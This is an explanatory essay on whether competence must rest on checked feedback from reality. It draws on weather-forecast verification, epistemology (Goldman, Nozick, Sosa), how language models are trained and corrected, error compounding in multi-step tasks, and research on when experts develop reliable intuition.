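# Must competence be grounded in checked contact with reality, and are AI systems grounded in this way?

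## What does it mean for competence to be grounded in contact with reality?

Competence is grounded in contact with reality when a person's or machine's judgements about some part of the world are regularly checked against evidence from it, and the person or machine receives the results. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback, unlike commentators whose predictions nobody records. Many people who study expertise, forecasting or AI think that judgements made without such feedback don't deserve much trust, however clever they sound.

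Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. The next day, the office checks a gauge to see whether it rained and records the result next to the forecast. One dry day proves little, but if it rains on only 30 of the next hundred days given a 70% chance, the forecaster is overestimating the chance of rain. Temperature forecasts are simpler to test. The Met Office (2026), Britain's national weather service, compared its forecasts for that spring with observations at about 120 sites. Its next-day maximum temperatures were within 2°C of the observed figure 95% of the time, and its five-day ones 77% of the time. For minimum temperatures, the figures were 86% and 59%. Someone who knows the 59% figure can decide not to plan around a frost forecast five days ahead.

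When a commentator says on television that a trade dispute could tip the region into recession, nobody records the prediction, it has no date, and almost any outcome will fit it. In Wharton Magazine's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock objects that such vague wording is compatible with a probability of 1% or 99%. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock describes the opposite case, a little-known forecaster named Bill Flack. Tetlock knows that Flack is good because independent observers dated, recorded and scored all his predictions.

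The commentator may be right more often than Flack. The trouble is that nobody can tell, and that includes the commentator.

A *check* compares a judgement with evidence that could show it to be wrong. Looking in the rain gauge is a check on the forecast, while rereading the forecast to see whether it sounds sensible is at most a very weak one. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists connected with the World Meteorological Organization, likens a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until the outcome is known. *Ground truth* is the record that the check uses as its standard. Despite its name, this record is imperfect, since gauges have errors and stations don't cover every valley. The working group admits that meteorologists mostly ignore errors in the record, "rightly or wrongly", and says they can get away with it when these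 errors are much smaller than the expected errors in the forecast.

*Feedback* is whatever comes back to the person who made the judgement and can change the next one. Checks and feedback can occur separately. An office could score its forecasters for years and never tell them the results. By contrast, the US National Weather Service's staff instruction *Verification* (2022) lets forecasters request the scores of their own airport forecasts. The commentator gets plenty of feedback, such as audience figures, letters and repeat invitations, but all of it concerns listeners' reactions to the prediction, not the recession itself. This is why the argument is about *checked* feedback.

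*Competence* is the ability to get some kind of question right reliably, on new cases as well as old ones, and more often than a person with no ability would. The last condition matters because someone can be right most of the time without any skill. The National Weather Service gives the example of a place where the wind stays free of strong gusts 80% of the time. Someone who predicts no strong gusts every day will be right 80% of the time and has no skill. The meteorologists' working group uses an invented year of rain forecasts in which 304 out of 365, or 83%, turn out correct. But 260 of the days were dry, so a forecaster who never predicted rain would have scored 71%.

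Even a good score is only evidence of competence. The National Weather Service doesn't use these scores to set the criteria for rating its forecasters, partly because no two forecasters face the same run of weather.

### Four uses of the word "grounding"

Philosophers, software companies and psychologists mean different things by "grounding", so a claim about AI that is true in one sense of the word can be false in another.

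Philosophers usually use "grounding" to mean *referential grounding*, the link that makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing in the world, as "Paris" is about Paris. The classic puzzle comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined a learner with no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more Chinese, never to an object. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether language models face the same problem. They identify five notions of grounding in the literature, including ties between words and sensory impressions and ties between words and other words, and argue that reference is the one that matters for Harnad's puzzle.

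Companies that sell AI systems tend to use "grounding" in a more practical sense. The documentation for Google Cloud's *Grounding API* defines it as the ability to connect a model's output to verifiable sources of information. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability by giving a model a document and a request. The model has to answer from the document alone, even where information from elsewhere contradicts it. So a false answer passes if it faithfully repeats the document's mistake. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) later reported results on this test alongside a separate one in which models answer factual questions from memory. Scores on the two tests can move in opposite directions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the memory questions (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on the document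 test (69.0% to 74.2%).

In the study of conversation, grounding is something people do together. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start with two pianists playing a Mozart duet, who have to agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and loudness. They can't begin without a large stock of shared knowledge and assumptions, which Clark and Brennan call common ground. Speakers need it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of "She did it", which makes little sense until it's settled who she is and what she did. Two people can understand each other perfectly even when they are talking about something that never happened.

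The remaining sense of "grounding", illustrated by the contrast between the forecaster and the commentator, is a connection between an agent's judgements and checked feedback from the things they are about. This sense is the subject from here on, and "grounding" without qualification refers to it.

The other kinds of grounding don't guarantee that a prediction is tested against reality. When the commentator says "recession", the word refers to recessions. The commentator may also quote the central bank's report accurately, and the audience may follow every word, but none of this tests the prediction. Testing is also possible without the other kinds of grounding. Engineers can check and readjust a formula that turns air pressure into a chance of rain every day for decades, and nobody has to decide first whether the formula's output means anything on its own.

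### Where a language model's answers come from

To judge whether AI systems are grounded in this sense, we need a rough idea of how a language model learns to answer as it does. It learns in a few stages, which differ in what the feedback is about.

The model first learns to predict text. It splits text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), turns each one into a long list of numbers, and estimates how probable every possible next token is. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, training then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable in that context. Training repeats this over an enormous body of writing.

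Training strictly checks the model's guesses, but they are guesses about text. If a web page says a bridge opened in 1932, and it actually opened in 1931, training on that page pushes the model towards 1932. Since a lot of writing is accurate, the model still learns a great deal about the world. Jacovi and colleagues grant this, but add that the training objective favours text that is plausible in general and doesn't directly reward factual accuracy.

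Developers then train the model further. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers that year's International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in capability increasingly come from this later training. In one common method, people score or compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Another method uses a *verifier*, a program or procedure that marks an output right or wrong without relying on anyone's approval, such as a proof checker or a set of tests run on a piece of code.

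Both methods give the model feedback after its main training, but Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that what matters is the target of the reward. Ratings reward answers that people approve of. If a rater looked up the year the bridge opened, the rating carries some information about the bridge. If the rater went by how confident the answer sounded, the model is in roughly the commentator's position, with an audience but no check against the facts. A verifier applies a standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the answer, though it can have gaps, as when a set of tests misses a bug.

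The last stage is use, where many systems now connect the model to tools. A search tool fetches documents and adds them to the text the model works from. A calculator or a database returns a result. With code execution, the model can write a function, run it, read the error message and try again. A *deployed system* is the model together with the tools, records, sensors, checkers and reviewers used for a given task. (Reynolds calls this an "arrangement".) A term like this is necessary because the same model may have a way to catch a certain mistake in one system but not in another.

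### Inherited and live correction

A model can learn arithmetic by answering many problems during training, while a verifier marks its answers and the training process adjusts its parameters accordingly. When the trained model is later asked for 47 × 86 and correctly writes 4,042, its answer depends on those earlier corrections. This is a case of *inherited correction*, the lasting effect in a trained model of errors that were found and fixed before its training ended.

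But the checker is no longer running. If the model slips today and writes 4,032, nothing in the system can notice.

Now suppose the same model has a calculator, and the system compares the two results before it answers. The model drafts 4,032, the calculator returns 4,042, and the system replaces the draft. This is *live correction*, which means the system has a working way to detect a new error now and change the output.

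The distinction comes from Reynolds (August 2026), who words it slightly differently. Reynolds calls the inherited kind "derivative answerability" and says a system has "corrective control" when it can detect and repair fresh errors. The title uses "grounding" in the philosophical sense of a link between words and things, and Reynolds argues that a system can have that link and still be unable to catch its own mistakes. On this view, a verifier strengthens what the model inherits, but however good the verifier was, it doesn't give the finished model a way to check whether today's figure is correct.

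A model that relies on correction inherited from training can still be more accurate than one that checks its answers. For example, a well-trained model with no tools may get more sums right than a weak model that uses its calculator badly. Arithmetic suits inherited correction unusually well because the answers never change, so a correction from last year still holds. Share prices and patients' temperatures do change, so inherited corrections about them go out of date.

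People have both kinds too. In a windowless room without instruments, the forecaster could still draw on years of corrected forecasts to make a sensible guess about the weather in May, but wouldn't know that a storm had formed this morning. The commentator has some grounding as well, from reading histories and statistics that other people checked. Hardly anybody is completely ungrounded, so the useful questions are how strongly competence is grounded and in what.

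That second part matters because work can be corrected against the wrong standard. Reynolds gives the example of propaganda, which can be heavily corrected to suit its audience and the party line. A model that trains on it can inherit the results of that correction without getting any closer to the facts.

It is an open empirical question whether the distinction also helps predict which systems will fail at which tasks. Reynolds proposes an experiment with medical questions, some answerable from guidelines and others only with a fresh measurement from the patient. Access to records should mainly help with the first kind, and a measuring tool with the second. If records helped equally with both, that would count against Reynolds's account. The definition doesn't depend on the result, because it concerns only whether a system has a path from a new error to its output.

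A system can have a calculator and still lack such a path, because the system may ignore the calculator's answer or the model may enter the wrong sum. Reynolds sets out five conditions that a working path has to meet. A path that works for one kind of error may also do nothing for another. Suppose an invoice is for 47 boxes at £86 each. The calculator will catch a mistake in the multiplication. But if the warehouse actually sent 46 boxes, the calculator will still give a total of £4,042, which is £86 too high, and the error will remain until somebody counts the boxes.

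## Why should judgement that is never checked not be trusted?

The argument against trusting unchecked judgement goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who makes many judgements about the world gets some of them wrong.
2. A wrong judgement often seems just as convincing, to whoever makes it, as a right one.
3. So it takes a check to find the wrong ones.
4. Errors that nobody finds stay where they are, and later judgements build on them.
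5. So if nobody ever checks an agent's judgements, its errors accumulate and nobody can tell how many there are.
6. It is unwise to rely on an agent when nobody has any idea how often it is wrong.
7. Therefore, judgement that nobody ever checks doesn't deserve trust.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, because if mistakes reliably came with a feeling of doubt, the television commentator could drop the doubtful predictions and keep the rest. Doubt is some evidence of a mistake, but its absence proves very little. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines someone who is wrong about Nixon but so dazzled by the presidency that even the most damaging Watergate evidence couldn't make them doubt him.

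### Three claims in one conclusion

"Doesn't deserve trust" is vague, and at least three different claims can hide behind it:

- The *claim about learning* is that competence can arise only through feedback from the world.
- The *claim about trust* is that we are entitled to rely on an agent only if its judgements have a checked record.
- The *claim about correction* is that an agent must be able to detect and repair new errors as it works.

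The claim about learning is the boldest, since a single skill acquired in some other way would refute it. It also needs an extra premise, because the seven steps don't address where skill comes from. The claim about trust follows most directly from those steps. The claim about correction requires more of an agent than a good record.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Norman, a clairvoyant invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour in 1980. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. If Norman was born with this power, the claim about learning is false. The claim about trust could still be true, because nobody, including Norman, has any record of how accurate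 his power is.

An apprentice mechanic on the first day has no record either, but starts the engine after every repair and redoes whatever failed. If it's reasonable to leave a car with the apprentice on those terms, the claim about trust is false, though the claim about correction may well be true. A language model without a calculator can have a good record but no way to catch its mistakes. If it has got nearly all of a million test sums right, it seems reasonable to rely on it for arithmetic, even though it couldn't catch a mistake it made today.

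A farmer might learn to predict frost from forty years of cold mornings without anyone writing down a single prediction. This is how skill arises, according to the claim about learning. But neighbours who cover their plants on the farmer's word go against the claim about trust, and it isn't obvious that they're being foolish.

### Sutton's Verification Principle

*Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) combines the claims about learning and correction. It is by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. According to his Verification Principle, an AI can "create and maintain" knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. The principle covers learning, which creates knowledge, as well as correction, which maintains it. Because the AI must do the verifying, a system that relies on people to find and fix its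 mistakes doesn't qualify, however good its record.

Sutton argues that if a system can't notice when it is wrong, people must, so it can never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand. Many early chess programs had this problem. Programmers told them what kinds of moves to make in what kinds of positions. As the rules multiplied, they interfered with each other, and the programs became brittle and needed constant maintenance. They lost out to programs like Deep Blue, which search through possible continuations and score each move by where it leads, so nobody has to tell them which moves are good.

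Even Deep Blue verified only part of its knowledge. It couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored positions with a formula that people had tuned, and it never tested that formula. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did assess and improve its own. Chess is also unusually easy to model, because programmers can write down exactly what each move does. Sutton contrasts this with wondering whether Leslie will be in her office if he brings her a bagel. An AI system can have a rule about that, but it can verify the rule only by finding out whether she was there.

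Contact with the world doesn't make judgement trustworthy unless the judgement is also checked. Sutton (2001) describes robots that use cameras to recognise doorways and act on what they recognise. He calls their knowledge "grounded", meaning tied to sensation and action. But if such a robot mistakes something for a doorway and can't get through it, it will go on recognising doorways in the same way unless a person intervenes. Sutton proposes attaching a test to the knowledge. A robot that can try to sit down, and can measure whether it succeeded, can improve its own idea of what counts as a chair.

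The principle's claim about maintaining knowledge has held up better than its claim about creating it. Language models (which Sutton has since criticised too) learn a great deal that is true from text they never verified, but without some further check they can't tell when any of it stops being true.

### What connects a belief to a fact?

A belief can be checked only if it rules something out. Yudkowsky's (2007) *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, which became a standard text of the online "rationalist" community, asks the reader to imagine dropping a bowling ball from a building about 120 metres high. Beliefs about gravity and the building's height together imply that the reader will hear the crash about five seconds later. If it comes after two, something in those beliefs is wrong. The essay also describes an English professor who teaches that a certain novelist is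 "retropositional", which shows in the novels' "alienated resublimation", but who can explain each term only by the other. A student can repeat this in an exam and still have no idea what to expect on opening one of the books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating". Much like the entries in Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary, they connect only to each other.

A belief that does predict something still needs evidence. *What is Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) defines evidence as an event "entangled" with the thing in question through cause and effect, so that the event turns out differently depending on the facts. People can see whether shoelaces are tied because light bounces differently off tied and untied laces. A machine that beeps when someone enters the winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps for losing ones.

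The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar test for knowledge in 1981, known as sensitivity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person knows something only if they wouldn't have believed it if it had been false. Suppose the weather office's rain gauge has jammed at zero. On a dry day, a forecaster who reads it will correctly believe that no rain has fallen. But the forecaster would have believed the same thing in a downpour, so the belief fails Nozick's test.

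Goldman instead looks at the process that produced the belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce many errors, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. According to his theory, *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, Jones believes he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards away than if he caught a glimpse from a great distance, because beliefs based on distant glimpses are wrong more often.

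Nozick's condition is about one belief in one situation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls local reliability. A record of past forecasts is direct evidence of global reliability, which a process has if it does well across many uses. To test local reliability, it's often better to interfere, for instance by pouring a cup of water into the gauge to see whether the reading moves.

Neither Nozick nor Goldman requires anyone to have done the checking. Goldman points out that a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it's justified, as when somebody learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence. On this view, reliability justifies a belief, and a checked record is only how we find out about the reliability. This makes Norman the clairvoyant an awkward case for Goldman. Norman's power is reliable, so his belief about the president should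 be justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly isn't.

One of Goldman's later responses, from 1992, appeals to track records again. In this "approved list" version, people first decide from experience which ways of forming beliefs have a good track record, and then call a belief justified if it came from one of those. Clairvoyance isn't on most people's lists, which explains why Norman's belief seems unjustified. But this is a theory of how people use the word "justified", and their lists can be wrong.

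Another philosopher, Ernest Sosa, adds that competence is always relative to certain conditions. Carter (2017), reviewing Sosa's book *Epistemology*, explains that for Sosa a competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. It has three parts. In driving, the *seat* is the skill in the driver's brain and body, which remains even when the driver is asleep. The *shape* is being awake, sober and alert, and the *situation* includes the road surface and the light. A hundred safe trips on dry roads in daylight are therefore good evidence that a driver is competent in those conditions, but much weaker evidence that the driver is competent on ice.

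Knowing one's limits is a competence too. In *The Virtue Epistemologists*, an interview with Marshall (2016), Sosa imagines a huntress, Diana, who takes a long shot in the dark while drunk and hits the target through skill with the bow. She shot well, but she shouldn't have taken the shot. An archer can also err by shooting only at targets a foot away, which would produce an excellent record but show little competence. Anyone who reads a record of forecasts also needs to know which forecasts the forecaster declined to make.

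### How unchecked errors add up

A simple example illustrates the fourth premise, that later judgements build on earlier errors. Suppose a job has six steps, an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and the job fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the agent will fail almost half its jobs, because the chance of getting all six steps right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of errors and lets the agent try once more, again with a 90% chance of success. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, 900 succeed the first time. The check catches 80 of the 100 failures, and the second try fixes 72 of those. Each step now succeeds 97.2% of the time, so all six steps succeed 0.972⁶, or about 84%, of the time. The check produces this improvement even though it misses a fifth of errors and the agent is no better at the work.

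| Steps in the job | Success without checks | Success with the check and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 84% |
| 10 | 35% | 75% |
| 20 | 12% | 57% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 24% |

The figures for long jobs are still bad, because a check of this quality only slows the decline.

They also depend on generous assumptions. One is that the check never rejects correct work. If it sends back a tenth of the correct steps to be redone, the six-step job succeeds about 80% of the time rather than 84%. Another is that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that failed because it misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again. If second tries work only half the time, the success rate drops from 84% to 69%.

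Assuming that steps fail independently can underestimate how often a whole job succeeds. If every step relies on a supplier's website that works perfectly on 90% of days and is down on the other 10%, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole job, even without checks. Many real jobs can also succeed despite a small mistake along the way.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies the 53% figure to an AI agent that buys goods in six steps: finding suppliers, comparing them, asking about customisation, negotiating, paying and verifying that the order arrived. The errors in this version come from the environment, such as a search page that lists stock that has already sold. If each response from the environment is correct with probability δ, a job of k steps succeeds with probability δᵏ. If the agent gets r tries at each step, the probability becomes [1 − (1 − δ)ʳ]ᵏ. With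 two tries at 90%, this comes to 94% for six steps. This is higher than 84% because the formula assumes the agent notices every failure.

Ding and Wang discuss failures that cluster, but their claim that success still falls exponentially with the number of steps unless some sessions are completely reliable is too strong. If each session had its own chance of success per step, spread evenly between 0 and 1, a job of k steps would succeed with probability 1/(k + 1), which falls much more slowly. They also argue that improving the environment has exponential returns while making the model more robust has linear ones at best. But if a step succeeds only when both the environment and the model work correctly, the two chances multiply, so raising either one from 90% to 95% helps the whole job equally.

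Ding and Wang build on this arithmetic to make a much wider argument about AI progress. They list four bottlenecks: the supply of training text is running out, models that imitate people inherit people's concepts, physical experiments are slow, and AI agents can't easily trust each other. They argue that all four are really shortages of verified information about the world, which extra computing power can amplify but not supply. For example, they argue that a model can generate as much text as anyone wants, but outside confirmation that the text is true is scarce.

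Ding and Wang go on to say that the best source of such confirmation available at industrial scale is commerce, where payments clear and parcels arrive. Both work at Alibaba Group, which runs this kind of commercial platform. They describe their position as platform-agnostic, and they admit that it's strongest for sourcing goods and weaker elsewhere. That seems right, since a delivered parcel is an excellent check on a purchasing agent, but it's hard to see how millions of parcels would help a machine discover a new concept in physics. They propose experiments that could refute the thesis, and until somebody runs them, it is best to treat it as a conjecture, though the compounding of errors doesn't depend on it.

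### Cases that don't seem to fit

Competence doesn't always depend on an individual's own practice or feedback. Newly hatched sea turtles have never seen the sea, but they find it by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon.

The usual reply is that natural selection did the checking, since hatchlings that crawled the wrong way mostly died without leaving descendants. But the claim about learning then holds only if it covers the history of the species, because it is false of each individual. Inherited skills like the turtle's can also go out of date. On a beach with street lamps, hatchlings crawl towards the lamps and have no way of finding out that the rule has stopped working.

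Human beings may have inborn beliefs too. Goldman suggests "Some events have causes" as one that people may be unable to give up, but doubts that this makes it justified. Sosa told Marshall that our brains predispose us, "as a gift of evolution", to absorb much of common sense without reasoning our way to it. But people absorb superstition and prejudice in much the same way. For Sosa, the difference is whether a belief comes from a sufficiently reliable source, which introspection alone won't show.

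Testimony is a bigger problem, because almost everything anyone knows comes from other people. Hardly anybody has personally checked the boiling point of mercury or their own date of birth. Yudkowsky answers that honest speech passes the connection on. If a friend looks down and says over the phone that her shoelaces are untied, her words depend on the shoelaces, and so does the listener's belief. The listener doesn't need to repeat the check, as long as somebody made it and the report arrived intact. Long chains are risky for the reason given above. If each of five people passes a story on correctly 90% of the time, and nobody happens to correct an earlier mistake, the last version is right only 59% of the time.

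Sosa compares the hearer to a football player who catches a touchdown pass. The catch matters, but much of the credit belongs to the quarterback and the blockers. Similarly, the hearer contributes some competence by listening carefully and understanding the language, but most of what makes the belief correct comes from earlier in the chain of testimony.

A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to the station knows of no record of the stranger's reliability, but is surely entitled to follow the directions anyway. Sosa thinks we may trust people by default, unless something counts against it, because human beings store and pass on beliefs with at least minimal reliability. If so, the claim about trust has to be loosened. The record can belong to a kind of source rather than to the individual stranger, and it can be rough when the stakes are low.

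Mathematical judgement needs checking too, even though mathematicians don't need to observe anything to prove a theorem. Other people can check a proof line by line, and a single bad step invalidates it. Computers can now do this checking, including for proofs that AI systems write. "Contact with reality" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the requirement, because mathematics can meet it without contact with the physical world. Goldman's character Nelson believes a very complicated mathematical truth because of hopelessly confused reasoning. He isn't justified in believing it, even though it couldn't possibly be false, and nobody should trust the next theorem he announces.

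The most famous objection to reliabilism is the *new evil demon problem*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces to a 1983 paper by Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer and a 1984 paper by Cohen. It takes the deceiving demon that Descartes used to ask whether we know anything, and uses it to test whether justified beliefs must come from reliable processes. In this version, the demon creates the whole apparent world of someone with exactly your experiences, memories and habits of reasoning. Nearly everything this person believes about their surroundings is false, so the processes behind those beliefs are unreliable. Yet the person reasons as carefully as you do, from what seems to be the same evidence. Most philosophers who have discussed the case feel that the victim is no less justified than you are. If that's right, a belief can be justified without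 coming from a reliable process.

Reliabilists have responded in several ways. Some deny that the victim's beliefs are justified and say that the victim only has an excuse for holding them. In 1986 Goldman suggested judging a process by how reliable it is in "normal" worlds, those that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable there, so the victim's beliefs count as justified. Critics objected that clairvoyance could then never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked. In 1988 Goldman distinguished strong justification, which requires reliability, from weak justification, which the victim has because they are blameless. BonJour replied that this misses the intuition that the victim is *as* justified as we are.

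The most helpful reply here is from Kent Bach and Mylan Engel, who distinguish between a person being justified and a belief being justified. A person can be justified in believing something, because they did nothing wrong, even though the belief itself is unjustified because it has a bad source. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel object that if the person is justified, it follows logically that the belief is too. However "justified" should be used, whether someone is to blame for a belief is clearly a different question from whether to rely on it, and the claim about trust concerns reliance. Suppose a prankster has been feeding false gauge readings to a careful forecaster. The forecaster is not to blame, but nobody who knows about the prankster should plan a harvest around the forecasts.

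The demon does challenge that claim in another way. Whenever the victim looks again, measures again or asks a friend, the result confirms what they thought, because the demon produces the results as well. A long, careful record of confirmed judgements can therefore be worthless if the same source controls both the judgements and the checks, which raises the problem of how to check the checks themselves.

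Finally, some decisions happen only once. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town below a volcano that may erupt can't repeat the decision a hundred times and count the successes. Goldman would answer that only a *type* of process can be reliable, because a single judgement can't be right 80% of the time. This is true even of weather forecasting, since tomorrow's weather also happens only once. The mayor can still examine how the volcanologists' method has done at other volcanoes.

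How reliable a prediction seems, however, depends on which type of method we count it under. "Predicting eruptions" is so broad that it includes both good and bad methods. "Predicting this eruption, from these readings, this week" covers only one case, so its success rate can only be 0% or 100%. Goldman recognised this difficulty, known as the generality problem, and admitted that he had no precise solution. In practice the mayor has to judge how similar the other volcanoes are, and the less similar they are, the weaker the evidence from their record.

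The mayor can also check parts of the decision, even though the decision as a whole is unique. Engineers can test whether the seismometers work, and a drill can show whether the buses can evacuate the town in six hours. These checks have to come early, because nobody can correct a decision to stay once the eruption has begun.

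## When does feedback produce real skill?

Thirty years in a job can make someone an expert or only more confident. The result depends heavily on the feedback the job provides and on whether the work has patterns that can be learned from that feedback.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about when feedback produces real skill, but they ended up agreeing on most of it. Klein had studied fire commanders and admired their judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He felt just as sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

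Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what is happening or what will happen next. People must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Fire commanders usually meet both conditions. Klein's team found that they usually thought of only one plan, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. More than a decade of experience had taught them how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't explain how at first, so researchers went through particular cases with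 them and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Stock pickers get plenty of practice and see prices every day, but they don't meet the first condition, a regular environment. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Feedback therefore isn't enough to produce skill, and neither is a regular environment. Burning buildings behave fairly regularly, but a commander who has never seen a skyscraper fire with damaged heat shielding has had no chance to learn how one develops.

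An environment can be regular even if individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good play wins more often over time, and people can learn to play well.

Kahneman and Klein also draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. An auditor, for example, may be excellent with unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. It is therefore risky to assume that someone who is good at one task is also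 good at a closely related one, and neither the professionals nor the people who rely on them can easily see where the skill stops.

A field can have regularities even when experienced people in it do badly. One review that Kahneman and Klein cite covered 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. In another study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, and on new cases the models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. The clinicians had learned something useful but applied it inconsistently.

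### Kind and wicked environments

An early twentieth-century physician in a New York hospital was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He would feel a patient's tongue and predict the disease, and he was always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a *wicked* learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* one, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and clearly connects outcomes to the judgements behind them. The physician got plenty of feedback, but all of it confirmed his method, so seeing more patients would only have made him more certain.

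*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases they later judge. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random variation, and wicked if they differ systematically. They can differ, for example, because the person never sees certain cases, because the cases have changed since the person learned from them, or because the person's own actions altered the results.

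A kind environment can still be very noisy, so someone in it may predict less accurately than someone in a mildly wicked one. But a larger sample will help with random error, which is often not true of a systematic mismatch.

Hiring illustrates two of these mismatches at once. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, 50 of them suited to the job, and hires 20 with no insight into who is suited. On average, 10 of the 20 are. The employer then gives all 20 a good mentor and plenty of training, and as a result 6 of the 10 unsuited people succeed along with the 10 suited ones. The employer sees 16 successes out of 20 and concludes that its interviews pick the right person 80% of the time. It never finds out that 40 of the 80 people it rejected were also suited.

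Drawing names from a hat would have produced the same 80%. The support also makes it hard to tell good judges of character from bad ones. If it rescues 60% of unsuited people, then employers with different levels of insight will see these results:

| Suited people among the 20 hired | Unsuited people who succeed with support | Success rate the employer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (much worse than chance) | 9 | 70% |
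| 10 (no insight) | 6 | 80% |
| 15 (good insight) | 3 | 90% |
| 20 (perfect insight) | 0 | 100% |

An employer who reliably prefers the wrong people still succeeds 70% of the time, which is often enough to stay confident. With only 20 hires, luck could easily explain the difference between 16 successes and 18.

In 1978, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth used this kind of selection problem to help explain why people stay confident in judgements that research has shown to be poor. The employer could test the interviews by hiring a few of the rejected applicants at random, giving them the same support as the chosen ones, and comparing the two groups. If both succeed equally often, the interviews add nothing. Few employers would want to pay for that experiment, which is one reason such beliefs last.

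Feedback can also show the full size of errors in one direction but not the other. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe shop managers who learn about demand from past sales. A manager who orders 100 coats and sells 70 knows that 30 were too many, but one who sells all 100 knows only that demand was at least 100. In experiments on this problem, people came to underestimate demand even when they knew the principles of stock management and earned money for accuracy.

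### Do experts know how accurate they are?

Kahneman and Klein agree that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. That confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, and weak information can fit together well. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which people read a case study in stages. The more they read, the more their confidence exceeded their accuracy. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff later asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Only 53% of the answers were correct, which is close to chance, but across their experiments people who were right about half the time were 65% to 70% confident.

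Some experts do much better. The usual test is *calibration*, how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. Larrick and Feiler report a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, which found that when American weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In research on judgement generally, people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

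Physicians did far worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. Doctors examined more than 1,500 patients with coughs and estimated the probability that each had pneumonia, and the researchers checked the estimates against chest X-rays. Of the patients given a probability of nearly 90%, fewer than 20% had pneumonia. The doctors may have overestimated partly out of caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

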